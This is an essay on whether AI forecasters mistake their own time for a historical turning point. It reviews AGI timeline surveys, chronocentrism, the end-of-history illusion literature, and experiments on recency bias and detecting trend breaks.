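# Do Forecasters of AI Progress Mistake Their Own Moment for the Turning Point?

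## What would it mean to mistake the present for the turning point?

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how quickly the world will change once it does. Researchers, companies and online forecasting platforms publish these estimates, many of which place the decisive years within the forecasters' own lifetimes. Critics suspect bias, because people in earlier periods also believed they were living at a turning point in history. Forecasters who give near dates reply that their estimates reflect changes in the evidence about AI.

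### AI timelines and takeoff

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The forecast dates vary with the definition used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also summarises a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about two other targets. The median answer gave a 50 percent probability that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

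A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasters with the same median can still disagree widely about the probabilities for other years. Suppose both say 2047 for AGI. One gives 10 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2060. The other gives 25 percent by 2035 but only 65 percent by 2100, because they think AGI might never arrive. This difference is visible only if forecasters give probabilities for several years.

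Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. As Sarma and colleagues report his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years (about 19 percent growth a year) before it ever doubles within one. The two measures can give different results. If AI improved very fast inside a laboratory that had not yet released it, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure while the economy grew much as before.

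"Turning point" can mean a date, such as the year the first AGI exists. AI may not measurably affect productivity or employment until well after that date. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 could therefore both be right.

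"Turning point" can also mean a change in the rate of progress. Forecasters have this in mind when they write about "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the most demanding sense, a turning point fixes the long-run future, so that later generations can do little to change it. Philosophers discuss this as the "hinge of history", the hypothesis that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. Evidence that AGI will arrive soon is not automatically evidence for a turning point in either of these senses. AGI could arrive in 2030, improve gradually from there, and leave the largest choices to people not yet born.

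### Chronocentrism

The sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" in the journal *Futures* in 1974 for the belief that one's own times are paramount and other periods pale beside them. The journalist Tom Standage later defined it as the egotism that one's own generation is "poised on the very cusp of ...". Bellemare quotes this definition in *Chronocentrism* and compares the idea to ethnocentrism. Fowles's definition concerns how much the present matters, while Standage's adds a claim about what will happen soon, which is closer to what AI forecasters say.

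Bellemare wrote shortly after the world's population reached seven billion, when commentators were announcing an era of famine. He objected that they had ignored a very long record of people finding ways to feed themselves, much as investors ignore the past when they say that this time it's different.

Standage (1998) uses the telegraph as his example in *Techno-nerds in stove-pipe hats*, describing how Americans greeted the first transatlantic cable in 1858 with hundred-gun salutes, fireworks and church services. President James Buchanan called it a more glorious triumph than any conqueror had won in battle. Tiffany's cut the leftover cable into four-inch pieces and sold them as souvenirs. Many Victorians expected the telegraph to end misunderstandings between nations and bring world peace, according to the textbook chapter *Impacts of the Telegraph*, and Nicholas Negroponte, the founder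 of MIT's Media Lab, had similar hopes for the internet.

The example discredits the Victorians less than it first seems. The telegraph also linked separate commodity markets, tightened imperial rule and helped bring in standard time zones, as the same chapter explains. The Victorians were wrong to expect peace from it, but they had a good case that it was important. Anyone who accuses a generation of chronocentrism needs to say which of its claims was false.

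### Three errors and their opposites

The accusation that AI forecasters mistake the present for the turning point covers at least three errors. A person can make any one of them without the others, and each has an opposite.

Sarma and colleagues cite a pattern in past predictions: forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, which looks like a habit of setting dates too near. The finding rests on a small set of predictions. In the reported end-of-history illusion, people say that they have changed a great deal in the past but will change little in the future. A forecaster who thought about technology that way would instead set dates too late.

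Forecasters may also predict near dates for a reason unrelated to how they see their own era. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that someone who predicts an event with no fixed date can often be proved right early but proved wrong only late. A forecaster who prefers credit now to credit in ten years therefore gains by overstating the chance of an early event. In their example, Alice leads a best-of-three match by one game to nil, so she can win the match in the second game but can lose it only in the third.

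Let *p* be the forecaster's honest probability that Alice wins the series, *e* the probability that she wins it in the second game, and *r* the extra weight that the forecaster puts on a reward that comes a game earlier. Suppose the reward depends on the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The most profitable forecast is then

(*p* + *er*) / (1 + *er*),

which is higher than *p* whenever the outcome is uncertain and both *e* and *r* are above zero. If *p* is 0.5, *e* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the forecaster does best by announcing about 0.55.

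Forecasters on Metaculus, an online platform that awards reputation points for accuracy, tend to expect events too soon. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a 25 percent chance, the fixed-date events happened 23.2 percent of the time and the events with only a deadline 17.1 percent. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters only with themselves. Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and few concerned AI. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to grow over longer periods, but they cannot tell from their data by how much.

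They attribute the gap mainly to impatience for reward. One reason they give is that forecasters' probabilities are too low, rather than too high, when a question asks whether the event will fail to happen. This is weaker support than they suggest. Someone who sincerely expected change too soon would also underestimate the chance of things staying as they are, so the reversal fits an honest bias about as well as a strategic one.

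**Forecasters might mistake the current method for the last one needed, or wrongly write it off.** Today's leading AI systems use deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, and developers have improved them largely by adding computing power and data. Sarma and colleagues write that whether more of this will be enough for AGI is arguably the central disagreement in the field. People who think it will be enough point to scaling laws, regular relationships between computing power, data and performance that have held over several orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and others reply that such systems lack an internal model of the world, and that AGI will require a different approach.

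A forecaster who expects the currently successful method to be the last one needed may be overweighting the present. A forecaster can also err by insisting on a further breakthrough when the existing method, with ordinary refinements, would be enough. The arrival date alone does not show which mistake was made, because a forecast of a near date could come true through a new method that arrived in time. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how systems from much larger training runs handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Scores on existing tests are less informative because both kinds of forecaster expect them to rise.

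Recency bias, the habit of giving the latest observations more weight than they deserve, would make forecasts swing with each new AI system. Forecasters who cling to an old estimate make the opposite mistake. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date forecast for machines to outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That is a large revision for a single year, but if the year's events provided enough new evidence to justify it, a smaller revision would have been an underreaction.

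### The cause of a belief and its truth

Even if someone proved that AI forecasters are chronocentric, it would not follow that AGI is far away. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is true or false directly from its origin. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, allows that a claim's history can be informative but says it is a mistake to judge the claim on its origin alone.

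Some writers think the label "genetic fallacy" has made people too quick to dismiss questions about where beliefs come from. The forum post *The Genetic Fallacy* suggests that a belief can be reliable only because of the process that produced it. People trust a move from the chess computer Deep Blue because they understand how the program searches, even though they can't check the whole search. The Blog of the APA (2021) gives an example of an unreliable process. Failing to notice an enemy was very dangerous for human ancestors, so people have inherited a tendency to detect other agents too readily, and they sometimes sense a presence in rustling leaves when nobody is there. Knowing this gives them a reason to trust the feeling less.

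If forecasters are so chronocentric that they would call AGI near in any period, whatever the facts, that is a reason to ignore their forecasts, but it is not evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose a person who has not yet heard any forecasts thinks it 10 percent likely that AGI is near, meaning less than 20 years away. If forecasters say "near" 95 percent of the time when it is near and 50 percent of the time when it is not, hearing them say "near" should raise that probability to about 17 percent. If they would say "near" regardless, hearing it should leave the probability at 10 percent, not lower it.

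A chronocentric forecaster and one who really is close to the event will both say that it is close. Their reasons may differ, and other people can check those reasons. For instance, a claim about the growth of computing power is true or false regardless of the psychology of the person who makes it.

Disbelief that the present is a turning point also has psychological causes. *19th-century cyberspace* (Times Higher Education, 1998), a review of Standage's book, remarks that discovering precedents is comforting because they hint that nothing is really new. A sceptic who brings up the telegraph may be enjoying that comfort and may still be right about AI.

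### Evidence that could separate bias from insight

Resolved forecasts would be the most direct evidence. With enough of them, we can check a forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events rated at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. We can't check forecasts of AGI's arrival this way because it can arrive for the first time only once. Forecasters have records on narrower, short-term questions about AI, but Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at those may not carry over to a loosely defined event many years off.

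Scoring a record too soon can also mislead. Events that have already happened disproportionately include ones that came sooner than expected, which Hoga and Lehmann call a "surprisingly early" bias. They avoided it by leaving out every question that might still have been open when they collected their data. Someone who scored only the AI milestones reached so far would find forecasters too cautious, even if their probabilities were sound. A collection of predictions whose dates have passed has the opposite bias, because it includes people who named near dates and leaves out those who named distant ones.

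Researchers can study how forecasters revise their AGI dates now, whether or not AGI ever arrives. If forecasters use information well, the direction of their last revision should not help predict the direction of the next. Those who jump to earlier dates after each impressive release and then drift back have been overreacting, while those who keep moving in the same direction after each release have probably been reacting too little.

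Median dates can mislead in such a test, because someone who thinks AGI has a constant 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year will name a median 20 years away every year until it arrives. These forecasts look like the habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, but they are consistent with each other. Several decades without AGI should still lower the 3.4 percent estimate. Probabilities of AGI by a fixed year, such as 2040, are easier to interpret. They should also fall a little with each year that passes without AGI, so a slow decline is not by itself a sign of bias.

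Comparing forecasters across periods comes closest to a direct test of chronocentrism. If people gave near dates just as readily decades ago, on much thinner evidence, then the evidence had little effect on the dates. Sarma and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had failed. Many past forecasts, however, were informal and had vague targets, so they are hard to compare with forecasts that state a definition and a probability.

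Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips became a target that chipmakers planned around, and Moore described it as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts that AGI is near may likewise draw money and researchers into AI and make AGI arrive sooner. In that case, even a forecast that came true wouldn't show that the forecaster had read the evidence well.

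## Do people think change stops with them?

The end-of-history illusion is people's belief that their own lives have mostly finished changing, whereas chronocentrism is a belief about history. Psychologists disagree about how common the illusion is.

### Six studies of personal change

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported six studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. Nearly all the participants volunteered through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five of these volunteers were women.

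In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short questionnaire on five personality traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Some of them, chosen at random, then answered again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest answered as they expected to ten years later. The researchers measured change as the size of the gap between a person's two sets of answers, regardless of direction.

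Personality becomes more stable with age, so a 50-year-old who expects to change less in the next ten years than in the last ten may be right. "The End of History Illusion" rules out that explanation by comparing how much 18-year-olds expected to change over the next decade with how much 28-year-olds remembered changing over the last one, then 19-year-olds with 29-year-olds, and so on, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered.

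Quoidbach and colleagues repeated the comparison for values and preferences, and then looked for a practical consequence.

| What people judged | Participants | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 7,519 | 0.14 |
| Core values, such as security and success | 2,717 | 0.46 |
| Favourite music, food, holiday and hobby, and best friend | 7,130 | 0.19 |
| Price they would pay for a concert | 170 | 0.16 |

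Psychologists usually call an effect of about 0.1 small and one of about 0.5 large. The effects for values and preferences were weaker in older people but still present among those over 50.

In the concert experiment, some participants named their favourite band and said how much they would pay now to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years earlier and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future pleasures because they expect their tastes to last. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the groups had different information. People looking back might have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it play many times. People looking ahead could not know any of this about their current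 favourite.

### Remembered change and measured change

Jarrett mainly objected that the researchers had not followed anyone over time. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, bad memory could explain the gap between the change they recall and the change they predict.

Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this. They compared their results with Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 would mean no change, the two MIDUS measurements scored 0.52. In their own sample, current and remembered personality scored 0.51, while current and predicted personality scored 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but predict too little future change.

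This comparison is weaker than it looks. MIDUS used a different personality questionnaire, as Jarrett noted. People's answers also vary from day to day, so tests taken on two different days will differ somewhat even if the person has not changed. There is less of this variation when someone describes their present and future selves in one sitting. Lasting change in MIDUS was therefore probably smaller than the 0.52 suggests, and closer to what people predicted.

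The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different problem, which would remain even if everyone's memory were perfect. Psychological Statistics' *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with an example. Suppose someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by 15 points in the next decade, to either 35 or 65, but has no idea in which direction. If a researcher asks for a single prediction, the person's best answer is the average, 50. The researcher then records a prediction of no change, although the person expects to change by 15 points.

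In general, let *c* be the current score, *X* the unknown future score and E the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Then

|E(*X*) − *c*| ≤ E|*X* − *c*|.

When a person thinks that both a rise and a fall are possible, the change that the researchers could read off the person's best prediction is smaller than the amount of change the person expects. So even people who understood their own future perfectly well would appear to underestimate change.

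The preference study has a similar weakness. Suppose someone thinks each of their five favourites has a 40 percent chance of changing. They expect two changes, but "the same" is the best answer to each question, so they appear to predict none. Participants had answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers reduced to two categories for clarity. On the original scale the effect was 0.06, about a third of the 0.19 in the main article.

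One follow-up study avoids Ellenberg's objection. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years or how much they would change over the next ten. People could answer without knowing the direction of the change, and they still predicted less change than others remembered. But this study relies on memory. According to Psychological Statistics, the illusion largely disappeared when commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the original data sets where they could. Some illusion may exist, but it is probably smaller than the first reports suggested.

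### Following the same people for two decades

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, compared predictions with what later happened. They used data from 2,390 people who took part in all three rounds of MIDUS, roughly nine years apart. In the second round, participants rated their current lives from 0 to 10, along with their lives ten years earlier and the lives they expected in ten years. The first and third rounds recorded their actual satisfaction at about those earlier and later times.

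Average satisfaction hardly moved across the three rounds (7.91, 7.98 and 7.94), while the average prediction for the future was 8.20. Younger and middle-aged people tended to expect too much improvement, and people over 60 tended to expect too much decline. Ignoring direction, Harris and Busseri found that 37.7 percent of individuals had predicted the right amount of change, 26.4 percent too much and 35.9 percent too little. They concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, contrary to the illusion.

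The same figures support a less critical summary. More people expected too little change than too much, and nearly three quarters were either accurate or expected too little. Most of those who expected too little had predicted no change, as Ellenberg's uncertain person would also do.

*Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) argued in reply that a stable average can hide much individual change, just as the average height of all the lifts in a skyscraper stays about the same while every lift moves. The paper reanalysed the MIDUS data by the size of each person's change and found that people had underestimated it by 0.15 points on the 0-to-10 scale. The underestimate was clear from the early forties to the early seventies. The few participants over 75 seemed to have expected too much change.

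In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) tried this method on their own sample and got nearly the same result. People predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, however, people had expected about a quarter of a point too much improvement. Both results are correct, because people can expect too much improvement and still underestimate how much they will change in either direction.

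Neither team addressed Ellenberg's objection, which also applies here. Someone who rates their life at 8 and thinks 7 and 9 equally likely in ten years will sensibly predict 8, and will then appear to have underestimated the change by a full point. Since the whole gap is only 0.15 points, it may not reflect any error of judgement.

The results that record the direction of change are more relevant to AI, because a forecast of when AGI will arrive can be too early or too late, and these errors can't be told apart without it. On the measure that more closely resembles a timeline, people under 60 expected too much improvement. But they were judging their own happiness, and optimism about that may not extend to machines.

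### Does the pattern hold for everyone and everything?

The four studies in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* suggest that the illusion varies by culture, which is evidence against its coming from something basic in how people think about time. British participants expected less change in their personalities and values than they remembered, while Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. The British participants also felt further away from their past selves, and people seem to use that feeling to judge how much they have changed.

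Some of the asymmetry may also reflect ordinary knowledge about ageing. In one of the studies in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the last ten years but expected no further change. Studies of real development show roughly this pattern, with openness rising until adolescence and then levelling off. This explanation applies less well to the findings of Quoidbach and colleagues, who compared people describing the same decade of life.

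In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) had 887 Americans rate how much people in general change, on average, in each of 25 characteristics between the ages of 15 and 90. The researchers then estimated the real changes from eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. The raters underestimated change in all five of the main personality traits, but overestimated it for most measures of how people feel about themselves and their lives, such as loneliness and life satisfaction.

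Wright and colleagues compared the characteristics with one another, so their results concern relative change. Participants who ranked personality too low had to rank something else too high, so the study cannot show whether people expect too little change overall. It does suggest that people are most likely to underestimate change in whatever they regard as a person's fixed core. Few people think of technology as fixed, which is a reason to doubt that the bias would carry over to AI.

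### From selves to technology

Jarrett asked in 2013 whether the illusion extended to other people or to human culture. Wright and colleagues have since studied beliefs about other people, but there seems to be no published test for technology. To run one, researchers would ask people how much a technology had changed in the last decade and how much it would change in the next, then wait to see how much it did change. To avoid Ellenberg's problem, they would also have to ask for probabilities rather than single best guesses.

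Whether the illusion extends to forecasts about technology depends on its cause. Quoidbach and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. One is that people think well of their own personalities and values and do not like to imagine replacing them. An engineer might feel the same way about a method they had helped to invent, but most forecasters have no such attachment to the current state of AI. The other is that people find future changes hard to imagine and wrongly take this as a sign that change is unlikely, an instance of the availability heuristic. This could easily apply to technology. Nobody in 2005 could have described the AI systems of 2025 in detail, and a forecaster who cannot picture the next advance may underestimate its likelihood.

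If the illusion did carry over, its most direct effect would be to make forecasts too conservative. Forecasters would set their dates for AGI too late, or expect a slow takeoff when the evidence pointed to a faster one.

The end-of-history illusion could make forecasts of AGI either too early or too late. Quoidbach and colleagues wrote that people see the present as the moment when they have finally become who they will remain. An AI researcher might believe that the field has finally found its lasting method. If they think this method can reach AGI with more computing power, they will give a near date, because no further invention has to come first. If they think it will stall short of AGI, they will give a distant date, because they don't expect a better method to replace it. In both cases they have underestimated how much methods will change. So even if forecasters were shown to have this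 illusion about AI, we couldn't tell whether their published timelines were too short or too long without also knowing what each of them thought the current method could do.

### Which events people call the most important

People can also overweight the present by ranking recent events as more important than older ones. Whatever they expect to happen next, forecasters who do this might treat the latest advance in AI as a turning point when it is one of many steps.

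For *Social Representations of Events and People in World History Across 12 Cultures* (2005), James Liu and colleagues asked people in six Asian and six Western samples to name the most important events in world history. The answers concentrated on the recent past and on politics and war, above all the two world wars. Liu and others repeated the exercise in more countries for *Representing World History in the 21st Century* (2009). Respondents also named the September 11 attacks and the Iraq War, which were then only a few years old.

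This might be bias, or the scale of events might really have grown. The world had about one billion people in 1800 and has more than eight billion now, so an event that affects one person in a hundred reaches eight times as many people as it did then. The Second World War killed more people than any earlier war. But the result changes if we measure by share of the population, because the Black Death killed a far larger proportion of Europeans than that war did.

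Importance can also mean how much of later history depended on an event. Older events have an advantage by that standard because they have had longer to produce consequences. Farming, for example, made cities, states and their wars possible. A list dominated by the last hundred years is hard to justify on this definition, unless one expects recent events to eventually have greater consequences. Respondents probably did not have a single definition in mind. They could also name only events they knew about, and they knew more about recent ones from school and the news.

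Liu and colleagues found that people gave little attention to science and economics. This complicates the comparison with AI, because if the public's preference for recent history applies mainly to wars and political leaders, it would not obviously lead people to exaggerate the importance of a new technology. AI forecasters are an unusual group, however, and may well give science and economics too much attention.

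Differences between age groups give clearer evidence of bias, because people of different ages are judging the same events. *Generations and Collective Memories* (Schuman and Scott, 1989) reports a 1985 survey that asked 1,410 American adults which national or world events of the previous 50 years seemed most important to them. People tended to choose events from their own adolescence and early adulthood. Those who were young in the 1940s were especially likely to name the Second World War, and those who were young in the 1960s and early 1970s were especially likely to name the Vietnam War. The actual importance of the two wars cannot explain why the answers varied with age.

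Judgements about society show a similar pattern. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert's *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023) found that people thought morality had declined during their lifetimes but saw no decline in the years before they were born. Transparent Replications, a project that repeats published psychology experiments, got the same result. A 70-year-old and a 20-year-old who both think this way disagree about whether morals were declining in the 1980s, so at least one of them must be wrong.

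Schuman and Scott's respondents did not just favour recent events, though. A 60-year-old who named the Second World War in 1985 chose a war that had ended 40 years earlier, when they were about 20. If AI researchers resemble them, they may give too much weight to the pace of progress early in their careers, whether that was a long slump or the rapid progress of deep learning. Researchers could test for this by comparing the timelines of forecasters who have seen the same evidence but entered the field in different decades.

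## How do people judge whether a trend has broken?

An unusually capable AI system could be a sign that progress has sped up or just a good result on the old trend. Companies face a similar problem when their competitors try something new. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers putting resources into an X-ray-based manufacturing method, concluded that the whole technology was shifting, and moved its own resources too, but the shift never came. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad, a mistake that ended its dominance of the American market and contributed to its bankruptcy. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, mention both cases but warn against reading too much into them. Psychologists and economists have studied the problem mainly through experiments in which the researchers know the right answer.

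### What comes easily to mind

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, because common things are usually easier to remember. But things can also be memorable because they are famous, dramatic or recent.

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names. Each list contained 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked whether there were more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other listeners tried to write down the names and remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the other 20.

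AGI has never been built, so people can't judge its likelihood by recalling past cases. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to imagine a story that leads to it from the present. If a convincing story comes to mind, they think the event is likely, and they then find it harder to imagine other outcomes. A vivid account of how a laboratory builds AGI within three years could therefore raise a reader's estimate of its likelihood without containing any new evidence. Tversky and Kahneman were speculating, and none of the ten experiments in their paper tested the idea.

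Availability can also make people expect too little. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that managers of flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of what they had to worry about. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512, and the correct one is 40,320. Participants had apparently worked out the first few products and extrapolated from these small numbers. A forecaster who has seen only the early part of an accelerating trend could underestimate it in the same way.

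### The latest evidence

Recency bias concerns the order in which evidence arrives. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model in which people adjust their current belief after each new piece of evidence. According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), in this model bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and good news raises a strong belief less.

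Suppose good news always closes half the gap between a person's belief and certainty, and bad news always cuts the belief in half. Someone who starts at 50 percent and hears good news and then bad goes up to 75 percent and then down to 37.5. If the bad news comes first, they go down to 25 percent and then up to 62.5. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the later item has more influence. When all the news is good, the order makes no difference, even if some items are stronger than others.

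*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that confirmed the prediction for conflicting evidence. The effect was larger when the pieces of evidence conflicted more sharply, and it persisted after training.

More recent evidence suggests that most people do not behave this way. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave participants four signals, one at a time, about which of two possibilities was true. In some sequences, three signals favoured one answer and one favoured the other. If each signal is right 60 percent of the time, a person should end up about 69 percent confident in the majority answer, regardless of the order. The order affected only a quarter to a third of participants, but their stated probability for the majority answer was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came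 last, and they often ended up favouring the wrong answer.

Sarnoff also found an error among the participants who ignored the order of the signals. After seeing the next signal, they were more confident if they had built up their belief signal by signal than if the experimenter had given them the same probability to start from. The difference reached 15 points, about what one extra signal would justify. If this carries over to AI, people who follow every release may become more certain than the releases warrant, even if they give the latest one no special weight.

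In these experiments the truth stayed fixed while the evidence came in, but it may change while a forecaster is watching for a break in a trend.

### Detecting a change of regime

Massey and Wu designed their experiments around this possibility. A computer drew coloured balls, starting with a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched ten draws in each of 18 rounds. After every ball, they stated the probability that the computer had switched, and they earned more money for more accurate answers.

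The researchers varied two settings and told participants the values:

- **How often change happens.** The chance of a switch before each draw was 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent.
- **How informative each ball is.** The majority colour made up 60, 75 or 90 percent of each bin. A blue ball was therefore 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely to come from the blue bin as from the red one.

Let *p* be the probability, before the next draw, that the computer has already switched. Let *q* be the chance of a switch before each draw, and *d* the number of times likelier a blue ball is after a switch. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a switch after a blue ball are

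*d* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*] / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

After a red ball, one divides by *d* instead of multiplying.

For the first draw, *p* is zero. If the chance of a switch is 2 percent and *d* is 1.5, the odds that the computer has switched, given a blue ball, are 1.5 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.031, which is a probability of 3 percent. In 1,000 such rounds, the computer would switch before the first draw in about 20, and 12 of these would produce a blue ball. But 392 of the other 980 rounds would also produce one, so only 12 of the 404 blue balls, or about 3 percent, would come from the blue bin.

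| Chance of a break beforehand | After a signal 1.5 times as likely following a break | After a signal 9 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 3 percent | 16 percent |
| 20 percent | 27 percent | 69 percent |

Even a highly informative signal leaves a rare break unlikely.

In this game, the probability of a switch depends on the order of the balls. With a 5 percent chance of a switch and the least informative bins, that probability is about 41 percent after three red balls and then three blue ones, but about 18 percent if the blue balls come first. When a trend can break, later evidence deserves more weight than earlier evidence, so weighting it more heavily is not in itself a bias.

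Massey and Wu expected people to focus on the balls and give too little weight to the two settings. They call this system neglect. People who respond to a blue ball in much the same way whatever the settings will overreact when change is rare and the balls are weak evidence, and underreact when change is common and the balls are strong evidence.

The first experiment supported this only in relative terms. In 11 of the 12 combinations of settings, participants typically raised their estimates too little after a blue ball. In the most changeable and informative combination, they raised them by 12 percentage points when they should have raised them by about 23. In the most stable and least informative one, they raised them by 2 points when they should have raised them by 6. As predicted, the shortfall in points was much larger in the first case, but it was slightly smaller as a share of the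 correct increase. Participants also hardly reacted to red balls, which should typically have lowered their estimates by about 3 points. Their estimates could therefore end up too high even though they had underreacted to each blue ball.

A second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, gives clearer support. Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final probability was nearly the same under different settings. One was the run of three red balls and three blue ones described above, where the correct answer was 41 percent. Another was red, red, blue, red, blue, red, with a 15 percent chance of a switch and bins that made a blue ball four times as likely after a switch as before it. The correct answer was again about 41 percent, although this sequence looks less like a change. People's final estimates tended to be too high when change was rare and the balls were weak evidence, and too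 low when change was common and the balls were strong evidence.

In the third experiment, 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball. They should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. In the most stable and least informative setting, they first did so when the true probability of a switch averaged 11 percent. In the least stable and most informative setting, they waited until it averaged 90 percent.

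The 11 percent figure probably exaggerates how readily people believed in a change. The red bin in that setting was 40 percent blue, and people who make repeated guesses often guess each outcome about as often as it occurs. Someone doing this would soon guess blue even if they were sure nothing had changed.

The students also changed their predictions 42 percent more often than they should have, whereas participants in the first experiment had mostly adjusted too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability stay close to their previous number, while people who must pick one of two answers can only keep their answer or switch. If so, the same AI researcher might adjust a numerical timeline too slowly and still be too quick to announce that the trend has broken.

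### Weak signals and strong ones

The pattern also appears when nothing can change and people only have to judge how strong a piece of evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks with different proportions of diamonds and spades. Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly found underreaction, but they had rarely used weak signals. This one included decks that were almost identical, so a card was only weak evidence of which deck it came from. People treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong.

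Let *S* be the strength of a signal, measured as the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it is under one possibility than the other. On average, people behaved as though the strength were

0.88 × *S*<sup>0.76</sup>.

On this curve, when a signal is 9 times as likely under one possibility as under the other, people treat it as only about 5 times as likely. They judge a signal about right when the true ratio is 1.8, and overreact to anything weaker. Massey and Wu's fitted model is similar: people treat a ratio of 9 as about 5.5 and a ratio of 1.5 as about 2.

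Augenblick and colleagues suggest this happens because people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how much to change their beliefs. They therefore tend to make a moderate change, which is too much for weak evidence and too little for strong evidence. As this explanation predicts, the bias was larger among people who had less practice at the task or said they were less certain of their answers.

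The researchers then asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win as a game went on. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

Betting and financial markets required another method because nobody knows the correct probabilities. Augenblick and colleagues used the fact that a rational forecaster's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as the forecaster's uncertainty falls. If a forecaster gives an event a 25 percent chance, their uncertainty, measured as the probability that it happens times the probability that it doesn't, is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. The squares of all the changes in their probability should also add up to 0.1875, on average, by the time the outcome is known. A higher average total is a sign of overreaction.

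Over about 20 years of data, the probabilities implied by the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved back and forth too much when the outcome was months away. In the last two weeks before the outcome, they moved by about the right amount or too little. Sports betting showed broadly the same pattern. Option prices are an imperfect measure of belief because they also reflect how traders feel about risk, but the agreement with the experiments makes the result more credible.

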